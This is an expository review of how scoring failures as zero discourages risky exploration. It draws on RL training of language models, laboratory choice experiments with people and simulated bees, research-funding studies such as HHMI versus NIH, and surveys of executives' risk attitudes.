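Among the versions that built on earlier solutions, training for the average result was hardly better than no training. Training for the best result did much better, but it beat the fastest human entry only with the adjustable β. All the versions scored failures as zero, so this scoring did not prevent ambitious solutions once the training goal changed. But the training goal made almost no difference when each attempt started from scratch. The comparison covers one task, and the researchers note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

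The reward formula may have contributed to the poor result for average reward. Reducing the running time from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds raises the reward by only about 5%. If the agent can reliably reproduce the slower program, attempting the faster one raises the average reward only if the attempt succeeds more than 95% of the time.

The full method also set records on other problems. It lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős' minimum overlap problem, a question about dividing numbers into two sets, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. A typical run cost a few hundred dollars. The method needs rewards that distinguish better solutions from worse ones, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave pass-or-fail tasks to future work. It is also suitable only for tasks where failed attempts do no harm, since it puts little weight on how bad they are.

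### A bonus for uncertainty

TTT-Discover can still lose variety. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the standard training objective, which they say penalizes high-variance proposals. Their main text supports this claim only by citing other papers. The claim is not true of average-reward training in general, because the average policy-gradient update does not depend on variance. It would hold in particular cases, such as GRPO with small groups when the better action usually loses.

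Their experiments don't test the claim either, because they compare their method with TTT-Discover, which already favours high rewards over reliable ones. Yet TTT-Discover lost variety on all four of their mathematical problems, and by the end of training a single type of solution made up 82–93% of its correct answers. This suggests that a model can settle on a few familiar solutions without being risk-averse, and the same may have happened to the research ideas of Si and colleagues.

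Riaz and colleagues train five slightly different versions of the model together and give attempts a bonus based on how much the versions' predictions for the next word differ. Disagreement probably means the model has more to learn there, whereas if all five are unsure in the same way, the text may just have several reasonable continuations. A further term in the training objective keeps the five versions from becoming identical.

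| Problem | Best reward, TTT-Discover | Best reward, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem | 0.6381 | 0.6406 |
| Second autocorrelation problem | 0.8532 | 0.8563 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.6302 | 2.6359 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 |

The answers stayed much more varied on all four problems, but the best reward improved on only three, by less than 0.4% each time. Each result comes from a single run. On the second autocorrelation problem, an optional time-saving feature lowered the best reward by 0.0148, almost five times the gain from the new method. The researchers switched the feature off for that problem after testing it.

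In another test on the circle problem, they removed the term that keeps the five versions different. The versions soon agreed almost completely, the bonus fell to nearly zero, and the best reward dropped back to 2.6302. The test shows that the bonus needs this term, but not how much each contributes, because removing the term also nearly eliminated the bonus.

The runs were also short, with 384 attempts each. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reached 0.9472 on the second autocorrelation problem without any bonus, using the same base model and 25,600 attempts. The new method matched the best known result on the circle problem within its 384 attempts. The extra variety may therefore speed up the search on some problems, but longer runs are needed to test whether it leads to better final solutions.

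## Experiments with people and animals

Researchers can separate the causes of cautious choices more easily in a laboratory than in a training run. They can keep the payoffs fixed and change only what people see, or keep the task fixed and change only how they pay people. But many people dislike risk before the experiment starts, so a preference for the safe option doesn't by itself show that they learned it from failure.

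### Showing people what they passed up

One design separates the hot stove effect from a built-in dislike of risk by testing Denrell's prediction that people take more risks when they can see the payoffs they passed up. People with partial feedback see only the payoff of the option they chose, while people with full feedback also see what the other option would have paid. A built-in dislike of risk should affect both groups, but the hot stove effect should affect only people with partial feedback.

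Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) made this comparison with 525 online participants in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*. Each person chose 100 times between two unlabelled buttons. The safe button always paid 250 points, and the risky one paid either 500 or nothing. The chance of getting 500 stayed at 50% for some people. For others, it rose steadily from 1% to 100% or fell from 100% to 1%.

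| Chance of 500 points | Rounds counted | Risky choices, partial feedback | Risky choices, full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 50% | All | 38% | 44% |
| Rising | 51–100 | 44% | 52% |
| Falling | 51–100 | 33% | 36% |

People with full feedback took more risks in all three versions, as the theory predicts, but the differences are small. In the steady version, with 72 people in one group and 92 in the other, both buttons were worth 250 points on average, yet people with full feedback still chose the risky button less than half of the time. Missing information therefore explains at most about half of the gap between 38% and an even split. Konstantinidis and colleagues suggest that ordinary risk aversion about gains is one reason people generally preferred the safe button. Better estimates may not explain all of the difference between the groups either, because seeing the other button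 give 500 points could cause regret and push people towards risk.

When the odds rose, people were slow to return to the risky button even with full feedback. The risky button became the better choice after round 50, but they didn't choose it more than half the time until after about round 75. The hot stove effect can't explain this delay, because these people saw every payoff. When the odds fell, people switched to the better button much sooner. Plain averaging doesn't explain the difference either, since the risky button's average payoff doesn't cross 250 until the very end in both versions.

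The researchers also fitted learning models to each person's choices. People who gave more weight to recent payoffs adapted better, whether the odds were rising or falling. But when the odds are steady, giving recent payoffs more weight strengthens the hot stove effect.

### When failures are rare

People who rely on a few past outcomes can also be too bold. Suppose a risky option pays 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, and a safe option pays 3. Someone who remembers only two outcomes of the risky option will remember no failures 64% of the time, and will then think it always pays 4. Relying on small samples therefore favours the risky option here, whereas the hot stove effect favours the safe one.

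In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) used this problem to compare the two tendencies. In a Kyoto laboratory, 42 students made 400 choices in each of three problems. They received partial feedback and were paid about a quarter of a US cent per point. Barron and Erev had earlier given the same problems to groups of 48 people.

| Option with the higher average | Other option | Chose the higher average, Barron and Erev | Chose the higher average, Fujikawa |
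|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points (80%) | 3 points for certain | 63% | 48% |
| 4 points (20%) | 3 points (25%) | 51% | 55% |
| 32 points (10%) | 3 points for certain | 28% | 22% |

Fujikawa concludes that the two tendencies roughly cancelled out in the first problem, so the hot stove effect must be stronger than the earlier results suggested. In the last problem, both tendencies favour the safe option, and the students chose it 78% of the time, although the risky option averaged 3.2 points.

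Students varied widely around the 48% average. In the first problem, one student took the risky option in all 400 rounds, three tried it once, one tried it twice and two never tried it. Quitting after one or two attempts fits the hot stove effect, though the published figures don't show whether those attempts failed. The two students who never tried the option can't have learned to avoid it from its failures.

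The experiment had no full-feedback group, so it can't separate the hot stove effect from an ordinary dislike of risk, which would also lead people to choose a guaranteed 3 points. The comparison with Barron and Erev involves different people in a different laboratory. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, also describe the basic effect as surprisingly difficult to produce in laboratory settings.

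### Learning traps

Rich and Gureckis found a clearer effect when people had to generalize from one option to others. They asked 101 people to play a beekeeper who meets 16 varieties of cartoon bee. The varieties differed in four features, such as striped or spotted bodies and single or double wings. Only the four dangerous varieties had a particular combination of two features. Harvesting honey from a friendly variety earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

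Suppose only striped bees with double wings are dangerous. After a few stings, a player may decide that all striped bees are dangerous and start avoiding them. This player never discovers that striped bees with single wings are friendly, and misses a third of the available honey.

After 64 rounds, the players took a test without feedback. Those who had learned with full feedback made the right choice 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those with partial feedback. The partial-feedback group's choices were also closer to a rule based on a single feature. On average, players in that group thought 35.8% of hives were dangerous, while those in the full-feedback group thought 28.2% were. The true figure was 25%. However, the full-feedback group did not earn significantly more on average, partly because a few of its members harvested from nearly every hive and got stung often.

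Each variety of bee always gave the same result, so this experiment doesn't show an aversion to variable outcomes in themselves. But to a player who ignores the wings, striped bees look like a gamble that wins 2 cents half the time and loses 10 cents the other half. A risk-neutral player with this belief is right to avoid them.

A computer model of the task fell into the same trap with partial feedback. It escaped when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen rounds, regardless of its choices. The trap therefore depends on which outcomes the learner misses, not just how many.

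Rich and Gureckis used the model to test two remedies. One gave each variety a distinctive mark, so that the learner would treat varieties separately. The other hid a random feature in a quarter of the rounds, to stop the learner from relying on one feature. Over 64 rounds, the marks helped only slightly and hiding features made the results worse, but both remedies helped over 320 rounds. In *The limits of learning* (2018), however, Rich and Gureckis report that people still fell into the trap despite several interventions that should have helped.

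In 2023, Ostrowski and colleagues reproduced the main result of the first 2018 experiment, according to FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in a public atlas of replications. The difference between the feedback groups in their use of one-feature rules was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original. In total, the entry lists two successful outcomes and one mixed one. Liu (2025) notes that the trap persists even when people have many chances to explore, and that trapped learners often fail to notice when the rewards change.

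In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik gave a similar task to children and adults. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true pattern better. Exploration can also lead to losses in such tasks, because the learner has to approach some options that turn out to be bad.

### Simulated bees and real ones

Animals can also prefer a steady reward to a variable one. The ecologist Leslie Real let bumblebees choose between two colours of artificial flower. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar, while a third of the yellow ones held 6 and the rest were empty. Both colours averaged 2 microlitres, but the bees made 85% of their visits to blue flowers. The traditional explanation is that each extra drop is worth less to a bee than the last.

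Niv, Joel and colleagues (2001) showed in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* that learning alone can produce risk aversion. They simulated bees that valued every drop of nectar equally. Each bee made 100 flower visits, and its genes determined how its small neural network learned from those visits. Bees that collected more nectar were more likely to have offspring, which inherited their genes with random mutations.

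During this evolution, one colour of flower always held 0.7 microlitres. A fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre, and the rest were empty. The colours swapped roles partway through each bee's life, so a bee did well only if it learned quickly. Bees that responded to rewards evolved in about half of the runs.

The researchers then gave these bees a choice between flowers that always held 0.5 microlitres and flowers that held 1 microlitre half the time. The averages were equal, but the bees preferred the constant flowers. They had evolved a learning rate of about 0.8, so each visit moved their estimate for that colour 80% of the way towards the amount they had just received. A single empty flower could lower an estimate from 0.5 to 0.1, where it stayed until the bee tried that colour again. Niv and colleagues prove for a broad class of choice rules that such learners visit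 the variable flower less than half the time, and less often at higher learning rates.

Bees that evolved with two constant colours also avoided variable flowers when they first met them. This suggests that the avoidance was not simply an inherited liking for constant flowers, which the other bees could have acquired because the constant colour was also the better one during their evolution. A small wheeled robot that used one of the evolved networks showed the same preference.

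People may show a weaker hot stove effect partly because they learn more slowly. Konstantinidis and colleagues estimated a median learning rate of 0.06 for people with partial feedback and steady odds. At this rate, a person's estimate for the risky button would have a standard deviation of about 44 points around the true average of 250, compared with about 204 points at the simulated bees' rate of 0.8.

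The simulation shows that diminishing value isn't needed to explain a preference for constant flowers. It doesn't show that real bumblebees learn this way, because either explanation could produce Real's result. Full feedback could help distinguish the two explanations. If bees could detect the nectar in flowers they passed up, learned avoidance should weaken, while a preference based on diminishing value should remain.

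Fast learning may also be useful in the wild. *Predator or provider?* simulates animals that learn from encounters with humans, some of whom are dangerous. Animals that learned faster, by giving recent encounters more weight, were more likely to avoid all humans, and an animal that avoided them completely could not unlearn this. This avoidance wastes opportunities if most humans are harmless, but can be worthwhile if even a few hunters pose a serious threat.

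### Paying people to explore

Payment can discourage exploration too. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested this with a simulated lemonade stand. In each of 20 periods, players chose a location, recipe, colour and price, then saw their profit. A letter from the previous manager recommended a good strategy for the business district. The school was a better location but needed a very different recipe and price, so a player who moved there would probably earn less at first.

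The researchers randomly assigned players to five contracts, with 46 to 78 people in each group. The fixed wage was 50 francs (50 US cents) per period. The other contracts paid half the profits, either from all 20 periods or from only the last ten.

| Contract | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Players at the best location in the final period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
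| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with a threat of termination | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with termination and compensation | 59% | 65% |

Ederer and Manso's exploration contract, which paid only for late profits, is based on Manso's theory. Players earned nothing in the first ten periods whether they succeeded or failed, so they lost no pay by experimenting. Under the contract that paid for all profits, players who tried a bad experiment immediately earned less than they would have with the old manager's strategy. The resulting caution lowered profits, which averaged 96 francs per period under that contract and 111 under the exploration contract.

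The fixed wage also removed the penalty for a failed experiment, but players put in less effort. They spent an average of 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 seconds under the exploration contract, and kept less complete records. Their average profit was 102 francs.

Players were cautious partly because they already disliked risk. When all profits counted, players who were more risk-averse in a separate test explored less and were less likely to find the best location. But even the less risk-averse players found it less often than under the exploration contract.

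Another experiment shows why a risk-neutral person might respond to these contracts in the same way. Thirty people chose where to prospect for gold in each of two rounds. The first mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time. The second had a 35% chance of being rich, and it yielded 100 nuggets every time if it was rich and nothing if it wasn't. Starting with the second mountain, and switching to the first only if the second yields nothing, produces an average of 102.5 nuggets over the two rounds, compared with 100 for using only the first mountain.

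The players received 10% of the gold but paid 0.25 nuggets for each attempt on the first mountain and 0.75 on the second. If both rounds counted towards their pay, exploring was worth 9.08 nuggets to them, less than the 9.50 from using only the first mountain. If only the second round counted, exploring was worth 5.58 and the best alternative 4.75. Nine of the 30 players tried the second mountain first when both rounds counted, and 24 did when only the second counted. When the chance of a rich mountain was just 5%, paying only for the second round lowered the owner's expected profit, given the players' choices, from about 76 nuggets to 59.

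The two termination contracts come closest to a direct test of how payment for failure affects exploration. In both, the game ended after ten periods if a player's total profit was below 800 francs, a target that players could reach without exploring. The only difference was that players whose game ended early received nothing under one contract and 250 francs under the other. The payment raised the share of early choices outside the business district from 47% to 59%. Players would not have gained by failing on purpose, because a player who continued and made a profit of 100 francs per period would earn 500 francs.

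The effect of compensation on finding the best location is less certain. The table's final-period figures for these two contracts exclude players whose game ended early, who made up 27% of players under the contract with compensation and 18% under the one without. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and compared locations after ten periods, the difference between the contracts was not statistically significant.

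Players might also have taken their contract as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, the researchers showed 70 people both main profit-sharing contracts and had each person roll a die to decide which one applied. The best location was still the final choice of more people with the exploration contract (69%) than of people paid for all profits (39%), so the difference did not depend on such hints.

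In a larger replication, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, Huang, Jiang and Li (2025) plan to test at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026, the registry still listed the study as ongoing and gave no results.

### Small stakes and quick retries

People in these experiments had very little to lose by failing, and they could usually try again within seconds. The average bonus in the study by Konstantinidis and colleagues was 26 cents. A scientist whose project fails may lose several years and have time for only a few more attempts. Laboratory tasks could therefore understate how strongly people avoid an option after it fails. They could also exaggerate the benefits of tolerating failure, because trying new strategies for a lemonade stand is quick and often leads to something better.

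Short tasks also leave out most of the social consequences of failure. A failed project can damage someone's reputation or make it harder to get the next job. In the lemonade stand experiment, participants who were terminated lost the chance to play ten more periods, worth about $5.

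## Evidence from research funding

Scientists who depend on grants may choose safer projects for fear of failure. A shortage of bold projects could come from reviewers, who decide which proposals to fund, or from researchers, who decide which proposals to write. A researcher who expects reviewers to reject a bold plan may never submit it, even if the reviewers would have liked it.

### What counts as risky research

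Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2021), in *Funding Risky Research*, call research risky when its outcome is uncertain and could range from an exceptional result to none. Outright losses are rare, so such a project resembles the risky action in the running example. Nobody can observe a project's odds directly, so many studies use novelty as a substitute. One measure of novelty is whether a paper cites journals that no earlier paper had cited together.

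With this measure, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in 2017 that novel papers had more citations on average and a wider spread. They were more likely than other papers both to become highly cited and to have few citations or none. For three years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited 1%, but after 15 years they were nearly twice as likely. Most grants last three to five years, so a reviewer who counts citations when a grant ends will undervalue highly novel work.

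Risky research is less clearly the better choice for the scientist. Franzoni and colleagues describe a study by Foster and colleagues of papers on chemical relationships. Papers that explored entirely new territory received 52% more citations on average than papers that repeated known relationships. If an unpublished project earns no citations, the risky strategy earns more citations on average only when its chance of publication is at least 66% of the safe strategy's. Franzoni and colleagues suspect that the extra citations do not make up for the failures. If so, a scientist who wants citations may be right to play safe, but society could still lose if other researchers would have learned from the failures.

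### The Howard Hughes comparison

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, chooses biomedical scientists rather than projects. It supports them for long terms (five years in the 1990s, seven more recently), lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects for shorter periods and is less forgiving at renewal. HHMI's terms resemble the exploration contract in Manso's theory. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the two funders to test whether such terms change what scientists do.

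The researchers compared HHMI appointees with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, because HHMI appoints outstanding people and the average NIH grantee would be a poor comparison. They used each scientist's record to estimate the probability of an HHMI appointment, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

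The HHMI appointment raised the number of papers appointees published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Appointees also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations, adjusted for age, than their least cited paper from before the appointment. Their papers' keywords became more novel, which suggests that they moved into new topics.

Selection could explain part of this. HHMI's panel may have seen promise that a publication record does not show, and weighting can balance only what is on record. Azoulay and colleagues answer that if HHMI had simply picked rising stars, they would have produced more hits but not more flops. But the appointees published 39% more papers overall, which weakens this argument. They had 35% more flops, so the share of flops hardly changed, while the share of top papers rose by about 41%. These comparisons are rough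 because each figure is a separate estimate. The count also leaves out projects that never led to a paper, so the true number of failures could be higher.

The comparison also does not show which of HHMI's terms mattered. Franzoni and colleagues point out that the cause could be the longer grants, the tolerance of early failure or something else.

### Which grants the NIH renews

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for a penalty within the NIH itself. They studied 103,164 funding cycles of the R01, the standard grant for a scientist with an independent laboratory, between 1980 and 2015. The NIH renewed 45.2% of them. The researchers measured the risk taken in each cycle in four ways, using only papers that acknowledged the grant:

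- Extreme outcomes: the gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers.
- Disruption: whether later work cites a paper without also citing the older papers it built on.
- Pivoting: the share of keyword pairs that were new to the investigator.
- Standing out: the share of keyword pairs that no other scientist funded through the same review committee had proposed that year.

The next table compares the riskiest and safest tenths of grants with the grants in between, after adjusting for the investigator, the institution and the type of grant.

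| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of the safest tenth | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 points | −4.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | +8.9 points | −2.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | +4.1 points | −2.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | +2.7 points | −1.3 points | 4.0 points |

Riskier grants were less likely to be renewed on every measure of risk. When risk was measured by disruption, most of the gap came from the safest grants being more likely to be renewed, rather than the riskiest being less likely.

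These are correlations, and Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim that risk taking caused the lower rates. Investigators who never applied for renewal are counted with those whom reviewers turned down. The first measure also depends on how the work turned out. A grant with one badly cited paper looks risky, so reviewers may have been responding to the poor result rather than to the risk. This objection applies less to pivoting, because investigators whose funded proposals had announced a change of topic faced a similar penalty when they carried it out.

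The sample excludes grants that produced no papers, the case closest to a score of zero, because most of the measures need at least one paper. The study therefore shows only how the NIH treats risky work that led to publications, and the penalty for a complete failure could be much larger.

Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think that this penalty is too large, though some penalty may be sensible if many risky projects are poor bets. First, the penalty tends to be larger for new investigators and in novel fields, where reviewers know least about what a project could be worth and exploration should be most useful. Second, among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that they had to meet a higher standard for renewal. For extreme outcomes, however, this second result reversed when the researchers adjusted for the grant's earlier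 productivity.

The patent result could also arise without bias. Suppose reviewers know each project's value and renew every project worth at least 1. Safe projects are worth 0.9 or 1.1, and risky ones 0.5 or 1.5. The renewed risky projects are then worth 1.5 and the renewed safe ones 1.1, even though reviewers applied the same threshold to both.

### How reviewers respond to novelty

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support research with high risks and high potential gains. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022), applicants with a history of highly novel papers were less likely to win an ERC grant, especially early in their careers. This was true even of applicants whose earlier work had been highly cited. Franzoni and colleagues report that most of the penalty arose in the first round, when panel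 members see only a short summary and a CV. Panel members for the early-career grants had an average of 137 proposals each to look at, which makes it tempting to use citation counts to save time. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) finds a similar penalty in a leading Swiss programme.

At the NIH, in contrast, Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novelty raised the chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it. They measured the novelty of the work done under each grant, whereas the ERC study measured the novelty of the applicant's past papers, so the findings do not directly conflict, but they show that novelty is a doubtful measure of risk. A new idea may be easy to test, and a scientist can take a large risk by persisting with an old one. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) gives the example of James Allison, who kept working on an immune treatment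 for cancer when most clinicians doubted the whole approach. His work led to an approved drug and a Nobel Prize.

In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Boudreau and colleagues assigned research proposals to expert reviewers and found that the most novel ones received lower scores. The reviewers' closeness to the topic did not explain this. In another experiment, described by Azoulay and Greenblatt, reviewers saw their colleagues' scores and could revise their own. They lowered their scores more in response to low scores than they raised them in response to high ones. Discussion may therefore lower a panel's score for a proposal its members disagree about.

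Scientists do not seem to want this outcome. In *Choose Your Moments*, a large sample of biomedical researchers chose between hypothetical projects with different sets of review scores. Funding agencies typically rank projects by the average score, but the researchers also valued disagreement among the reviewers.

Averaging reviewers' scores can penalize disagreement when scores have a maximum, though averaging alone does not. Suppose three reviewers score proposals from 1 to 10, and there is only enough money to fund proposals that average at least 9. A proposal with three 9s is funded, but one with two 10s and a 6 averages 8.67 and is not. The two reviewers who gave it 10s cannot make up for the 6, however much they like the proposal, because 10 is the highest score they can give.

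Peer review cannot be the only cause of caution. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation ran a programme for high-risk research in which its own staff chose projects without outside reviewers. Franzoni and colleagues report that the staff routinely spent only a small part of the money available.

There is less evidence on what researchers choose to propose, since agencies rarely release rejected applications. One NIH institute investigated why its spending on the most basic research was falling, and found that scientists were asking for 21% less money for it. Its director suspected that scientists thought the institute wanted only work on diseases. Basic research is not always risky, but the case shows how a belief about reviewers can change what scientists propose. In the Swiss study, by contrast, scientists who did novel research were more likely than others to apply.

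### Judging plans and judging results

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, argue that proposals would be cautious even if reviewers had no dislike of risk. In their model, a study is valuable if it changes what scientists believe. Before a study, its expected value is the sum, over all possible results, of

(probability of the result) × (value of the change in beliefs).

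Grant reviewers have to judge a proposal by how likely they think its possible results are. A researcher who will be judged on the finished work can rely on their own estimates instead, and if they disagree with the field, they may expect their results to surprise it.

In the paper's numerical example, the value of learning is the squared distance between a belief and the truth. Suppose an experiment would settle a claim that everyone except the researcher thinks is 10% likely to be true. The result is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to the field if the claim is true and 0.1² = 0.01 if it is false. Reviewers therefore expect a value of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while a researcher who is 90% sure of the claim expects 0.73. A second experiment would settle a question on which everyone's belief is 50%, so it is worth 0.25 whatever the result. The researcher should propose the second experiment to a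 grant panel, but would rather submit the results of the first to a journal.

Reviewers may be right to reject the first experiment. If the field's 10% estimate is accurate, the study is worth only 0.09 on average, and the researcher is overconfident. Gross and Bergstrom describe the effects of the two kinds of review but do not claim that either is better for science.

Their 2021 argument is compatible with their 2024 contract model, in which paying researchers for results makes them too cautious. In the 2021 model, they compared judging results with judging proposals and assumed that researchers care only about the average value of their work. The 2024 comparison was between pay for results and equal pay for everyone, with researchers who dislike an uncertain income.

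The same example can show both effects. If the reward equals the value of the results, a risk-neutral researcher will choose the surprising experiment whenever they think the claim is more than 30% likely. If the researcher's welfare is the square root of the reward, the threshold rises to 50%. Judging results therefore allows bold projects that a panel would refuse, but the fear of ending up with almost nothing still deters researchers from some of them.

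Most scientists face both kinds of review, since they need a grant to do the work and a publication afterwards. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of scientists who had received fast emergency funding for Covid-19 research. Of those surveyed, 78% said that with steady, unrestricted funding they would change their research "a lot", and 44% said they would test hypotheses that others thought unlikely. These are stated intentions from people who had sought out an unusual funder.

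### Scientists and trained agents

A project with no publishable result adds nothing to a scientist's record, even if the laboratory learned from it, much as a failed attempt scored as zero adds nothing to an agent's reward. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that a bold project that failed can also look the same as a poor idea. ERC applicants who reached the second round and lost were less likely to write novel papers afterwards than those who won. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that the losing applicants had learned that panels do not reward risk, though these applicants may simply have lacked the money for bolder work.

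The biggest difference is that failure can end a scientist's career, while a language model in training can fail thousands of times and still get the next task. Many US medical researchers pay their own salaries out of grants, so losing one can mean losing the job. Katalin Karikó submitted more than 20 applications, initially for small sums, to study medical uses of messenger RNA. After repeated rejections, the University of Pennsylvania took away her faculty position. Her later work with Drew Weissman, partly funded by a grant he held for another subject, made the messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 possible. Her case shows how much an applicant can lose, though one famous success does not show that reviewers are usually wrong about such proposals.

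Scientists also know the funding rules in advance, so they can avoid a risky topic without ever having failed at one, whereas an agent that starts with no knowledge of its rewards has to learn from its own attempts. Scientists can also choose which funding to seek. Bold scientists may look for funders like HHMI, and cautious ones may prefer projects that are easy to renew, so differences in their work may reflect who sought each kind of funding as well as the funding rules. An agent cannot choose its training programme, so researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the scoring rule at random.

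### What might encourage bolder projects

The evidence for funding people for longer periods is mixed. The HHMI study supports this approach, but ERC grants are also long and generous, and Veugelers and colleagues found no significant increase in risky research among senior scientists who won one. Early-career winners did more risky research only relative to applicants who lost in the second round. Those applicants became more cautious, so the grant may have kept winners from doing the same without making them take more risks.

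Special programmes for risky research are small. The NIH made 106 such awards in 2021, equal to 1.4% of its standard grants by number and 1.8% by money. Universities can also pay for early tests themselves. A scheme at the California Institute of Technology gave its scientists $25,000 to $250,000 a year for two years, with a decision within days. They could find out that an idea didn't work without using up an application to a national agency, and if it did work, they had the preliminary data that grant panels expect.

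Funders can also release money in stages and stop early if a project shows no promise. Franzoni and colleagues think this suits only research that is cheap to start and quickly shows whether it is working. With prizes, funders don't have to judge proposals, but researchers must find the money for the work themselves and are paid nothing if they fail. Prizes may therefore attract mainly people who enjoy risk or overestimate their chances.

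A lottery among all proposals that meet a minimum standard would help proposals that reviewers disagree about. If 30% of proposals meet the standard and there is money for 10%, each qualifying proposal has a one-in-three chance, including some that a strict ranking would have rejected. But safe proposals get the same chance, and a lottery does not help a scientist whose project later fails. In 2021, Franzoni and colleagues found that too few funders had used lotteries for a proper analysis.

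Another idea is the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), a study of public review records, favours funding the next proposals in the ranking instead. Azoulay (2023) proposed four randomized trials of changes to NIH review. Random assignment would show whether a new rule changes which projects get funded, without the doubt about selection that remains in the HHMI comparison.

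## Evidence from companies

Career-concern models predict that managers will turn down some projects that would benefit their company, because a failure could harm their own careers. To confirm this, researchers have to show both that the rejected projects would have benefited the company and that managers rejected them to protect their careers.

### What managers say about risk

An early way to measure managers' attitudes to risk was to offer them choices between sure sums and gambles at many stakes, then draw a curve of how much each amount was worth to them. Swalm published such curves in 1966. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2022) cites them as evidence that attitudes vary considerably even within one company, so one manager may reject an investment that others would accept. Harvey, in *A Prescriptive Model for Averse-Prone Risk Attitudes*, lists Swalm's work among five studies relevant to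 the common pattern that most people avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses.

*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, a 1987 article by March and Shapira, reports that executives depart from decision theory in how they think about risk. Executives pay little attention to probability estimates, focus on performance targets, and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. A target can make the same person cautious or bold. For example, a manager choosing between a certain profit of 1.5 and a 40% chance of 3 will prefer the 40% chance if they need a profit of 2, but the certain profit if they need only 1. Shapira later surveyed 700 managers and reported in *Risk Taking* that they imagine possible scenarios rather than estimate probabilities. The wish to stay in control and avoid especially dangerous results strongly influenced their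 decisions.

A later survey asked about a specific investment. Koller, Lovallo and Williams (2011), in *A bias against investment?*, report answers from more than 1,500 executives in 90 countries, all with some experience of investment decisions. The executives considered a project that could lose $100 million or gain $400 million, and said how high a risk of loss they would accept. Most gave a figure between 1% and 20%, although the project would be worthwhile on average up to a 75% risk. (The 75% is correct if the $400 million includes the return of the $100 million invested. If it is all profit, the limit is 80%.)

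At a 20% risk of loss, the project still makes an average profit of $220 million. An executive who refuses anything riskier is treating each dollar lost as equal to 12 dollars gained.

The executives were just as cautious when the amounts were $10 million and $40 million. Ordinary risk aversion about the company's money should fade as the stakes shrink, so it doesn't explain this. Under exponential utility, someone who stops at a 20% risk for the large project should accept a risk of up to about 69% for the small one. The answers make more sense if a failure counts the same whatever its size, as it might on a manager's record. They would also make sense if executives paid little attention to the numbers, as March and Shapira suggest.

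The survey can't separate these explanations, because the question did not mention any consequences for the executive. Some executives may also have distrusted the forecast. People who propose projects often exaggerate the likely gains, so an experienced executive might demand a wide margin even on a hypothetical project. A better test would tell half of the executives, chosen at random, that the result would not affect their own evaluation.

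The same executives thought their companies were too cautious. About two-thirds said that spending more on product development would create more value. Of those who had noticed three or more common decision biases in their company, 58% said it had passed up investments that would have helped, compared with 44% of those who had noticed none. These are opinions given in hindsight, when it is easier to see which investments would have paid off.

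### Twenty good projects

A company that runs many projects can tolerate more risk on each than a manager who is responsible for only one. Suppose each of 20 managers can start a project that costs 1 and returns 4 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The projects succeed or fail independently.

| | One manager's project | All 20 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 20 |
| Average return | 1.6 | 32 |
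| Average profit | 0.6 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of profit | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Chance of losing money | 60% | 5% |

The company loses money only if fewer than five projects succeed, but each manager has a 60% chance of getting a failure on their record. If a failure harms a manager's career as much as a success helps it, the manager will reject any project with less than a 50% chance of success, even though the company would want any project with more than a 25% chance. If all 20 managers refuse, the company gives up an average profit of 12.

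A method for setting a company's attitude to risk can produce the same mistake. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* describes a rule of thumb, from a 1995 study of oil exploration by Walls and colleagues, that sets a unit's risk tolerance at about a quarter of its annual budget. Risk tolerance is the number R in the utility function 1 − e^(−profit/R), and a lower R means more caution. A project in this example is acceptable only if R is above about 2.7. A company with a budget of 20 has an R of 5 and accepts every project. If it divides the budget equally among the 20 managers and applies the rule to each, each manager's R is only 0.25 and every manager refuses.

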